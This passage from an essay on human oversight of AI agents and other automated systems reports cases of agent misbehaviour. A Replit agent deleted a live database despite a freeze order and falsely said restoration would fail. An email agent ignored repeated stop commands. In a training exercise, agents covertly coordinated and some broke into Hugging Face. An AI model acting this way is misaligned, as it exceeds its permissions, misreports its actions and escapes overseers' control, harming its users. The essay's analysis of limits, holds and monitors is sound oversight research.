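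Manual approval is probably most useful early on. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, points out that people learn what the system does by reading every output at the start of a deployment. Approval becomes a problem once it is routine and the volume of outputs has grown.

### Two deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit and posting about it. After about a week, he told the agent to change nothing without his permission. On 18 July he reported that it had deleted his live database anyway, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that restoring an earlier version would not work, but it worked when he tried it.

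On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones and working on a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

Lemkin could not intervene because he learned of the command only after it had run. His freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing else enforced it. The agent also described the damage incorrectly, and if he had believed its account, a temporary loss could have become permanent.

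In the second case, someone was watching the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described letting OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, sort her email. She had tried it for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, she asked it to suggest what to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she agreed. The inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to keep working, and she said the compression dropped her instruction.

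The agent began clearing the inbox in bulk. Yue saw this on her phone and told it to stop, then told it again more forcefully, but it carried on. She ran to the computer and shut the program down. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue noticed the problem, understood it and decided what to do while the deletion was still running. Most of the delay came from reaching a control that worked. Her messages went to the program that was deleting the emails, so they could stop the deletion only if that program acted on them. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button available does not prove effective control, and a chat window is a weaker control than a button.

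Afterwards the agent apologised and added a rule to its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. This correction was not very convincing, since Yue had given it essentially the same instruction at the start.

Both accounts come mainly from the users' own posts, though Replit confirmed the deletion. They show that an agent responsible for remembering to ask for approval can make changes without asking, even when the user has required approval for every change. Two cases can't show how often this happens.

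### More output than anyone can read

Some organisations now run so many agents that nobody could watch them all. In October 2026 Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that by August the hours worked by the company's interactive agents outnumbered its employees' hours by six to one. They also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department:

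| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The last figure amounts to about 6.4 million words, more than one person could read in a week even by using all 168 hours. Nobody needs to read all of it, just as managers don't need to read every draft their staff discard. But somebody has to decide what to read, and agents give them little help. One engineer at Anthropic compared agents to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. A supervisor who can't tell which request matters will tend to answer the first one they see.

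Employees respond by doing what the report calls meta-work, which includes writing standing instructions, building monitors and having one agent check another. According to Neely, meta-work rose from 10 to 22 per cent of agent sessions in six months. This doesn't show how much of their own time staff spend managing agents. According to Hochstein, the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29 per cent.

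Sources disagree about another figure in the report. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80 per cent of delays in sessions come from agents waiting for people. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, writes that agents spend 80 per cent of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person. The second claim is much stronger, but it fits Hochstein's remark that agents spend more time waiting than working. Neely adds that the idle time includes hours when the person has gone home. For supervision, a waiting agent is harmless, like Olsen and Wood's robots.

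OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, was on a far larger scale. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of work, and even at 1,000 words an hour each, they would have written 880 million words. One person reading full time would need about 28 years to read them. Keeping up with the run would have taken nearly 670 people reading day and night.

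Nobody had to review the record of the agents' actions to verify the mathematics, because the agents produced a proof that a computer could check. The record matters more for questions about how the agents found the proof. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, writes that OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed data from a researcher who was close to solving the problem. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies seeing the researcher's work and says the researcher's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced the model. The proof can't settle that dispute, which is about what the agents had access to.

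Davenport argues that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents and that governments should outlaw large swarms. The number is a guess, and the fan-out formulas imply that the limit depends on how long each agent can safely go without attention. A thousand agents that can only write and check proofs may need less supervision than five with access to a company's payments.

His most worrying example is a training exercise in which 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately. They found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A small sample is enough to find misbehaviour that common. Reading the logs of five agents picked at random would have given a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the 700. Rare faults are much harder to find this way. If one agent in 10,000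 does something dangerous, reading 200 logs at random gives only a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

### When later review still controls something

Someone who reads an agent's record afterwards can sometimes still act in time, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Anthropic reports that the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and that its engineers review the finished code in the morning. The review may come eight hours or more later, but the proposed changes wait for it. The engineers can still act in time as long as the agents can't affect anything outside their own workspace during the night.

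Review after harm has occurred can still limit further harm. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills every night and a fault makes it overpay by $200 each time. Someone who checks the record weekly and corrects the fault limits the loss to $1,400, while a quarterly check allows about $18,000. If the agent had instead deleted the company's only copy of its accounts on the first night, review could do little more than document the loss, unless it helped protect another system.

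Later review therefore works only if the company can survive a single failure, the fault would otherwise recur, and the reviewer can change the agent before it recurs too often. Replit's response met these conditions. It came too late to prevent Lemkin's loss, but separating the databases could protect every other customer.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the last condition was mostly missing. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The team used this feedback to update the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before exposing students to its effects.

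That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the tutors' corrections changed nothing for most of the term. The tutors found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their comments mattered. A better interface made the work more stimulating but didn't remove that doubt. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing link between correction and effect is a problem with the oversight itself. The study is small, but the problem is likely to recur wherever people review logs and nobody shows them what changed as a result, which gives them little reason to keep reading carefully.

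Later review is also harder with large teams of agents, because it works by correcting the runs that follow. If 10,000 agents start at once with the same faulty instruction, all of them may act on it before anyone has read the first log. If an organisation starts 100 of them and reads a sample of the logs before starting the rest, reviewers can correct the instruction for the remaining agents. A staged release would have limited CrowdStrike's faulty update in a similar way.

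### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. A provider must design the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its limits, notice anomalies and resist the tendency to overtrust it. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state.

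The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Anthropic has argued against such a requirement because it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but its experiment with the testers supports it. The article also doesn't set a maximum time for noticing a problem or stopping the system. A stop control that works only after the damage is done would hardly be effective oversight, but the article leaves that judgement to standards, regulators and courts.

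Article 14 will not cover many agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, classify agents that screen job applicants as high-risk, but list only lighter duties under the Act for ordinary coding agents. Article 14 would therefore probably not have covered agents like Lemkin's and Yue's.

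The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to a delay, so the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The technical standard meant to turn Article 14 into specific requirements was still a working draft in April 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is ill-suited to systems intended to run with little human involvement.

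Suppose a recruitment agent rejects 300 applicants on Monday night, and interviews begin the following week. On Tuesday a recruiter reads 60 of the rejections and finds three that are clearly wrong. At that rate there would be about 15 mistakes among the 300, so the recruiter checks the other 240 and invites those wrongly rejected to interview. The review happens after the agent has acted but before interviews begin, so the recruiter can still reverse the decisions, as Article 14 provides for.

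If the company reads the same record in a quarterly audit, it can correct the agent before the next vacancy, but by then somebody else has this job. The article's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. That aim weighs against an argument the company might make, that the audit counts as oversight during use because the agent stays in use for years.

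## Limits and pauses set in advance

A company that audits its recruitment agent once a quarter can still require the agent to pause after 50 rejections until a recruiter has read some of them. The agent pauses even if nobody is watching, so the recruiter doesn't have to work faster. The company sets this limit before the agent starts, while there is time to think, and enforces it in a way the agent can't bypass.

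### Hard limits

A hard limit is a rule that software enforces by checking each action before it takes effect and rejecting any that would break the rule. It can cap the size of an action, the number of actions per minute, or total spending, or it can restrict which tools and accounts a system may use.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers to use such limits. Knight Capital broke the rule in 2012. A broker's systems must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also reject duplicates and orders of an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period. Checking orders over a short period matters because a thousand small orders can do as much damage as one large one. The broker must keep its financial limits under its own "direct and exclusive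 control" and review its controls at least once a year.

The rule leaves the numbers to each firm, and firms often choose badly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists problems that the US brokers' self-regulator has found, including limits too high for the firm's business, temporary increases that nobody reversed and order types that the checks did not cover. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a firm that had set its volume limit at five times a share's average daily trading and later cut it to 30 per cent of the average.

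At Citigroup in London, some limits worked and others failed on the same order. On 2 May 2022, a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, this created a $444 billion order to sell 349 European stocks.

The order system produced 711 alerts in one window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* counts 65 of these as hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The other 646 were soft blocks, all of which the trader dismissed. The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended much of that selling, but the algorithm sold $1.4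 billion before the trader cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after entering the order. European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The order had a limit of $2 billion for each stock, but the average was about $1.3 billion. The desk had no hard limit on the order's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. A total limit of $1 billion would have rejected this order while still allowing one 17 times the intended size.

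### An alert within five seconds

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) also covers orders that have already cleared the limits. Firms that trade by algorithm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it, and the firms must have a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible.

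An alert that takes five seconds is too slow for some faults. Knight's router would have passed its $2 million account limit before the alert sounded. The Citigroup algorithm was much slower. It sold about $100 million a minute on average, so it would have sold about $8 million before the alert. If a supervisor had pressed the kill switch a minute later, the algorithm would have stopped at about $108 million, but ten minutes spent finding out what had gone wrong would have let it sell about $1 billion.

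A person who receives such an alert can therefore cancel all orders by following a rehearsed rule, but can't diagnose the fault first. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and a faulty program may send new orders unless somebody also disconnects it.

At Citigroup, the alerts didn't lead to any action. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about the order. A second team's system filtered out all but eight of them. That team emailed the covering desk 35 minutes after the trader entered the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

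### Circuit breakers

A firm's own limits can't stop a market fall that many firms cause together. After the 2010 crash, *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* (Chilton, 2010) called for "deep breath mechanisms", which are brief, more standardised halts that would give buyers time to return.

US exchanges now use a system called limit up–limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band normally extends 5 per cent either way for S&P 500 companies and 10 per cent for most smaller companies. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate circuit breakers halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent,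 unless it is late afternoon. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

A five-minute halt, unlike the five-second pause in 2010, gives staff time to check whether a price is real and how much their firm has lost. But the evidence on whether halts calm markets is mixed. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with moments when trading had continued, matched by time of day and price change. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 per cent higher than after the matched moments, and volatility was 50 to 115 per cent higher. However, the exchange's staff had chosen when to halt, often because of news, and that news may have caused some of the difference.

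Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, tested several rules on a simulated market with 54 trading programs and two exchanges that slowed down at different times. Limits on how much each trader could hold made the price swings more violent. Stopping trades after a large fall within a minute made the swings smaller, and the best trigger was a fall of 20 to 30 per cent. Lee and colleagues blame much of the instability on exchanges that change their rules during trading. But they had programmed some traders to start selling as soon as the larger exchange slowed down, so the simulation's design partly produced that finding. The simulated prices also fell much further than most real ones, so the 20 to 30 per cent figure doesn't show where a real exchange should set its trigger.

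Uneven halts caused trouble on 24 August 2015, when the limit up–limit down rule triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds. Many funds stopped trading while the shares they held continued to trade, and in some cases the reverse happened. Arbitrageurs then had no reliable way to bring the funds' prices back into line with those of the shares.

The prospect of a halt can also encourage the selling that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose the market has fallen 4 per cent and trading will halt if the fall reaches 5 per cent. An investor who planned to sell in the afternoon may sell now for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough people do this, their selling triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

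China's stock market gave an example of the magnet effect in January 2016. A new rule halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 per cent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January, the rule's first day. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within 13 minutes of opening, and the fall reached 7 per cent about a minute after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, but the speed of the fall from 5 to 7 per cent fits the effect well.

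Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on how the limit is designed. Researchers found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared a daily upper limit, though the evidence for lower limits was weaker. A study in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction instead of a long stop, found no such effect. The US market fell 7 per cent on each of four days in March 2020 but never reached the 13 per cent threshold, and a working group of the exchanges found no significant magnet effect. A halt probably attracts less selling if investors know they will be able to trade again soon. China's second threshold, by contrast, was close to the first and stopped trading until the next day.

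### Slower clocks

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim propose a regular pause that occurs whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a firm can profit from being a few millionths of a second ahead. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price.

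In their model, a dealer offers to buy a share slightly below its current value and to sell it slightly above. Each investor who trades with the dealer pays a margin of h. Now and then, public news changes the share's value by J. The dealer rushes to cancel the outdated offers, while other fast firms rush to trade against them. Even if all N firms are equally fast, the dealer wins this race only one time in N. Any of the firms could choose to be the dealer, so in equilibrium dealing and racing must be equally profitable. If all price jumps have the same size, this gives:

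investor trades per minute × h = jumps per minute × (J − h)

With nine investor trades and one 10-cent jump per minute, the margin h is 1 cent. The formula doesn't include the firms' speed, so if they all buy faster equipment, investors pay the same margin and the firms gain nothing from the expense.

Suppose instead that the exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds and one firm is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the others. Its speed helps only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which happens one time in a thousand. Even then, several firms that want the same outdated offer must outbid one another, which removes most of the profit.

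Budish, Cramton and Shim found evidence of such a race in the prices of E-minis and SPY, the two investments that arbitrageurs kept in line before the 2010 crash. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical profitable price gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap barely changed. In a later study of the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill found about one race a minute in the average FTSE 100 share. They estimated that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17 per cent.

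This is strong evidence that the race is wasteful, but not that batch auctions would prevent crashes. Switching to auctions at intervals made no obvious difference to stability in a simulated market run by Lee and colleagues. A tenth of a second is also too short for a human supervisor to use. Auctions would instead help supervision indirectly, because a check that takes a few milliseconds would put traders at almost no disadvantage. Before the market access rule, some brokers let customers' orders reach exchanges without any checks, partly because checks took time.

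### A minimum time for lethal decisions

A delay has to be longer if it is meant to give people time to react. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a delay of at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would exempt defences against incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it.

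The lower bound comes from research on drivers taking over from automated cars, who need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and keep gaining understanding until about seven. For the upper bound, ARI cites research in which a delay of about ten seconds in position data made it harder to tell friend from enemy. This is weak support, because working from old data is a different problem from having more time to look at current data.

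ARI's proposed five-second minimum is probably too short to change much. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza would already comply, and so would the Maven user who signed off on one target every 45 seconds. ARI says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds. If the British inquiry's figure of about a minute is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. ARI concedes that its rule might not have prevented that incident, and says armed forces could raise the minimum.

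ARI itself raises the objection that China or Russia may not wait. How much this matters depends on L, the loss from being the only slow side. In a planned strike on a building, a five-second delay makes almost no difference, so a state can follow the rule even if others don't. L is enormous against an incoming missile, but the rule doesn't apply there. The objection is strongest for cases in between, such as drones fighting other drones, but a commander would probably use the waiver in those cases, so the rule would apply mainly where L is small. For planned strikes, L would often be small even with a minimum delay of several minutes, which would give an officer time to read the file.

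### Holding an agent's irreversible actions

An organisation can place a hold on types of action that somebody has marked in advance as irreversible, such as large payments, so that an AI agent can't take them until a person approves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this as moving the human decision upstream, with an accountable person defining which reversible actions the machine may take at full speed. Other actions wait for approval, and if they can't wait, the machine can't take them at all.

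Holds delay an agent's work. *Relic* (2026), a study of organisations made up of AI agents, found that clearer displays helped people understand a decision sooner, but that people still took longer to decide than the agents took to act. Some delay is acceptable for many agents, though. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents already in use, 66 per cent allowed response times of minutes or longer.

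Nannini and colleagues propose suspending only the steps that depend on the held action. Suppose an online shop holds all refunds above $50 for approval, and its agent plans to pay a customer a $900 refund, email them that the money is on its way, and summarise the week's complaints for a manufacturer. The email has to wait with the payment, but the agent can write the summary in the meantime. Once a person has decided, the system checks the dependent steps again before carrying them out. The approval design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) similarly lets the agent work on other tasks, and saves the exact details of the held action so that they can't change before approval.

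It is hard to know which steps are independent. Suppose the agent also closes the customer's account. This needs no information from the payment, but it may make a refund dispute harder to settle. A rule based only on the flow of data between steps would allow it.

Existing software may also fail to pause everything its users expect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents, five of which could ask for approval before an action. In all five, a pause for approval did not stop other actions already running in parallel. A person could therefore reject a plan after part of it had taken effect, and a faster answer would not have helped. An agent can sensibly continue harmless work during a pause, but every irreversible action needs its own pause. Khan fixed the problem with a separate program that every irreversible action had to pass through, which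 works only if the agent cannot bypass it.

An approval can also go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) replayed scripted cases in which circumstances changed between approval and action. When the system checked only at the time of approval, it let through 15 of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead. Checking again just before acting reduced this to one, but it also raised the number of actions referred to a person from 5 to 14 out of 43, which would lengthen any review queue.

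Somebody also has to decide what happens if the supervisor doesn't answer. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that treats a held action as rejected when the hold expires. *Relic* mentions letting another authorised member of the organisation proceed instead. For irreversible actions, rejection is usually the better default, because otherwise an action can go ahead simply because the supervisor is absent.

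### Setting a limit from the loss and the delay

The shop doesn't hold refunds of $50 or less, so it needs another way to limit the damage if the agent starts paying people who are owed nothing. Suppose it can tolerate a loss of $3,000, a fault could run for 5 minutes before the first sign of trouble, and the supervisor needs another 10 minutes to stop the agent. Then:

maximum rate = tolerable loss ÷ (largest loss per action × (time before the first sign + supervisory delay))

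This gives 3,000 ÷ (50 × 15), or 4 refunds a minute. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Change | Maximum rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4 a minute |
| Supervisor needs 25 minutes instead of 10 | 2 a minute |
| Largest refund without approval is $25 | 8 a minute |
| Four agents could share the same fault | 1 a minute each |

If the shop normally pays six refunds a minute, it has to accept a larger loss, lower the $50 threshold, or notice and stop faults sooner.

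The rate limit works only if the supervisor responds on time. At night, the shop could instead allow 60 refunds in total, then make the agent wait until a person renews the allowance. However late the supervisor is, the agent can't lose more than $3,000 in refunds, though the shop loses working time while the agent waits.

Limits on activity alone are easier to set but protect less. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives a sample specification that allows one agent 25 tool calls and the whole application 180 seconds and $1 in running costs. These limits would stop an agent that had got stuck, but one of the 25 calls could still make a million-dollar payment.

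### Harm that no limit measures

Suppose the shop's agent pays every refund correctly but attaches another customer's order history to each email. The number of refunds, the amounts and the running costs all stay within their limits, so nothing stops the agent. The shop could have set up a check on attachments, but only if somebody had anticipated this kind of error.

Checking each action separately may not be enough. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that an agent allowed to read a database and to send messages outside the company can do harm by doing one after the other. A rule could forbid that particular sequence, but they consider enforcing rules that require judgement, such as a rule that each action must still serve the application's purpose, an open problem.

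A list of permitted tools protects against surprises better than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks tools that nobody considered. But it doesn't block unexpected uses of a permitted tool, and the refund agent needs email, so email has to stay on the list. Pauses can also fail in ways nobody considered. China's regulators had prepared for a panic, but apparently not for investors selling because of the circuit breaker itself.

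The shop's cap of 60 refunds still helps a little. If each refund leads to one email, the agent can expose at most 60 customers' details before it has to stop. Whoever renews the allowance can then end the leak if they read some of the emails as well as the payment totals.

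## Giving time-critical authority to automatic supervisors

The refund agent stayed within every limit while it sent customers' order histories to strangers. Somebody would have had to read the first email and spot the mistake before it went out, and nobody can check every email at an agent's pace. An automatic supervisor is a machine that monitors another machine as fast as that machine acts and can block or stop it. Software that isolates an infected laptop is a simple example. Engineers have long studied when a machine should have this authority, and much of their work concerns aircraft.

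### An engine failure near the point of no return

Suppose an engine alarm sounds while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. The pilots can stop, or take off on the remaining engine and come back to land. The usual rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to take off, because too little runway is left to stop. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. In an example from Business & Commercial Aviation (2019), a pilot who begins to stop 2 seconds after V1 needs another 500 feet and runs off the runway.

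The rule is simple but hard to apply. In *Adaptive Automation* (2003), Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, writes that pilots have only 1 or 2 seconds to recognise the alarm, work out what has happened, decide and pull back the throttles. The sensor may be wrong, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. Inagaki built a probabilistic model of the decision that included false alarms, misjudgements and hesitation.

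He proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. Far below V1, the pilot should have the authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the alarm is real. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Assume that the computer stops the take-off at every alarm, and that the pilot recognises every false alarm but sometimes responds too late to a real one. The expected losses are then:

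loss if the pilot decides = p × h × L

loss if the computer decides = (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real, h is the chance that the pilot responds too late, L is the harm from a late response, and F is the harm from stopping for a false alarm. In this example, L is 20, and F is 1 at low speed and 5 near V1, where stopping is more dangerous.

| Speed | Alarms that are real | Chance the pilot is late | Loss if the pilot decides | Loss if the computer decides |
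|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Almost at V1 | 90% | 20% | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Almost at V1 | 50% | 20% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

With these numbers, the computer should decide near V1 only if more than about 56 per cent of alarms are real. A shortage of time doesn't justify handing over authority if the alarm is unreliable.

The message "Engine failure" means stop if it appears before V1 and go if it appears after, and pilots sometimes misinterpret it. Inagaki proved that if pilots are to keep authority throughout, the display has to show "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in an experiment he ran with two colleagues, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. A pilot with one second to obey the word "Abort" also contributes very little judgement.

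Another option is to let people decide when to hand over control. The engineer William Rouse objected that people have the least attention to spare for instructing a machine when they most need its help. Inagaki reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, people managed their work more efficiently if they chose when to switch the automation on, but in another, tired participants often failed to switch it on when they should have.

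### Warning a driver or braking for them

A similar choice arises when the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind doesn't react. A computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared the two:

chance that a warning prevents the crash = a × b × c

chance that automatic braking prevents it = a × b

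Here a is the chance that the computer recognises the danger, b is the chance that it detects that the driver isn't braking, and c is the chance that a warned driver responds properly. If these are 95, 99 and 80 per cent, a warning prevents 75 per cent of the crashes and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

The warning system and the automatic braking system make equally many mistakes on a clear road, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking may cause a rear-end crash. The computer can make fewer mistakes by waiting for more information, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking has the advantage that it can wait much longer, because it doesn't need the driver to respond.

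People accept some interventions more readily than others. In simulator experiments with a computer that never made mistakes, drivers accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake themselves. They were less willing to accept a system that blocked them from changing lanes in front of a faster car, even though blocking them prevented more accidents than warning them did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest a compromise in which the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can still force it to turn.

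However, an override has to transfer control cleanly. In 1994 an Airbus pilot approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally switched the autopilot to a mode for abandoning the landing. He decided to land anyway but did not cancel the mode correctly. As he pushed harder to bring the aircraft down, the autopilot countered with stronger inputs to make it climb, and the aircraft crashed.

### Pulling up at the last moment

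Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. They stay unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The U.S. Air Force describes a training flight in which a student passed out and his F-16 was less than four seconds from hitting the ground. The jet then rolled upright, pulled up and levelled off by itself.

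The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. According to Air Force Magazine, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain before take-off. In flight, the software locates the aircraft, profiles the highest ground ahead and constantly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover. If that path is about to meet the ground, the software warns the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control.

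The trigger is based on time because a fixed altitude would be too low for a fast, steep dive. In tests, pilots flew towards the ground at many angles and didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The engineers therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then, a pilot who was flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up already, and one who hadn't would have too little time to recover unaided, so the system takes very little useful authority away from the pilot.

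Engineers had previously tried six warning systems on the F-16, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond to warnings, and conscious pilots received so many early warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, because the system can't recover an aircraft if the pilot has switched it off.

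*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) adapts the idea to small civilian aircraft using three principles: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It defines a nuisance alert as one that is inappropriate or unnecessary in the circumstances, even though the system is working as designed. It classes an activation as unsafe, rather than a nuisance, if the pilot would have to step in quickly to prevent an accident.

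The military system has a good record. The Aviationist reports that by 2022 the Air Force credited it with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that 13 pilots were in the 12 F-16s. These counts come from the system's operator and one of its developers, and deciding that an aircraft would otherwise have crashed takes some judgement. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes only one of the three F-22 cases as completely confirmed. There is little doubt, though, that the unconscious student would have crashed without the system.

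Crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground cause 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that an automatic ground collision avoidance system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy now plans to install the system too.

### The first thirty minutes at a nuclear plant

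Nuclear engineers divide authority in a similar way over a much longer period. When instruments detect a serious fault, automatic systems shut down the reactor within seconds and start emergency cooling if needed. The common safety levels set by the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) for existing reactors require designers to make safety functions automatic or passive, so that operators do not have to act in the first 30 minutes of an accident, and to justify any exception.

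The 30 minutes are meant to give operators time to understand the situation before they choose an action. The number is a round figure, not a measurement of how long a diagnosis takes. American practice is instead to compare the time each action needs with the time available. Some newer designs allow operators much longer. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, for example, is designed to keep its core cool for 72 hours without operator action or outside power.

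Giving operators a period in which they don't have to act doesn't stop them from acting wrongly. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes after the accident began. The operators soon cut the flow because a misleading water-level reading made them think the system held too much water. Water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. No one blocked the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

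The automatic system had acted correctly, and people had overruled it before they understood the fault. After the accident, plants adopted procedures based on symptoms such as pressure and temperature, so operators could respond safely without first diagnosing the cause. The procedures also set conditions for turning off the emergency cooling. An automatic supervisor needs a similar rule for when people may overrule it, especially if its action looks wrong to someone who has just arrived.

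The best arrangement also depends on what the designer wants to improve. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator. The procedure took the least time when the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it, but operators had the lightest workload when the computer acted and informed them afterwards.

### AI models that monitor agents

An AI monitor is a model that reads what an agent does and flags or blocks actions that look dangerous. It can be much faster than a person and doesn't get tired during a long session. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

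Developers also use monitors during training and testing. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. In summer 2026, outside evaluators examined the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents and found gaps.

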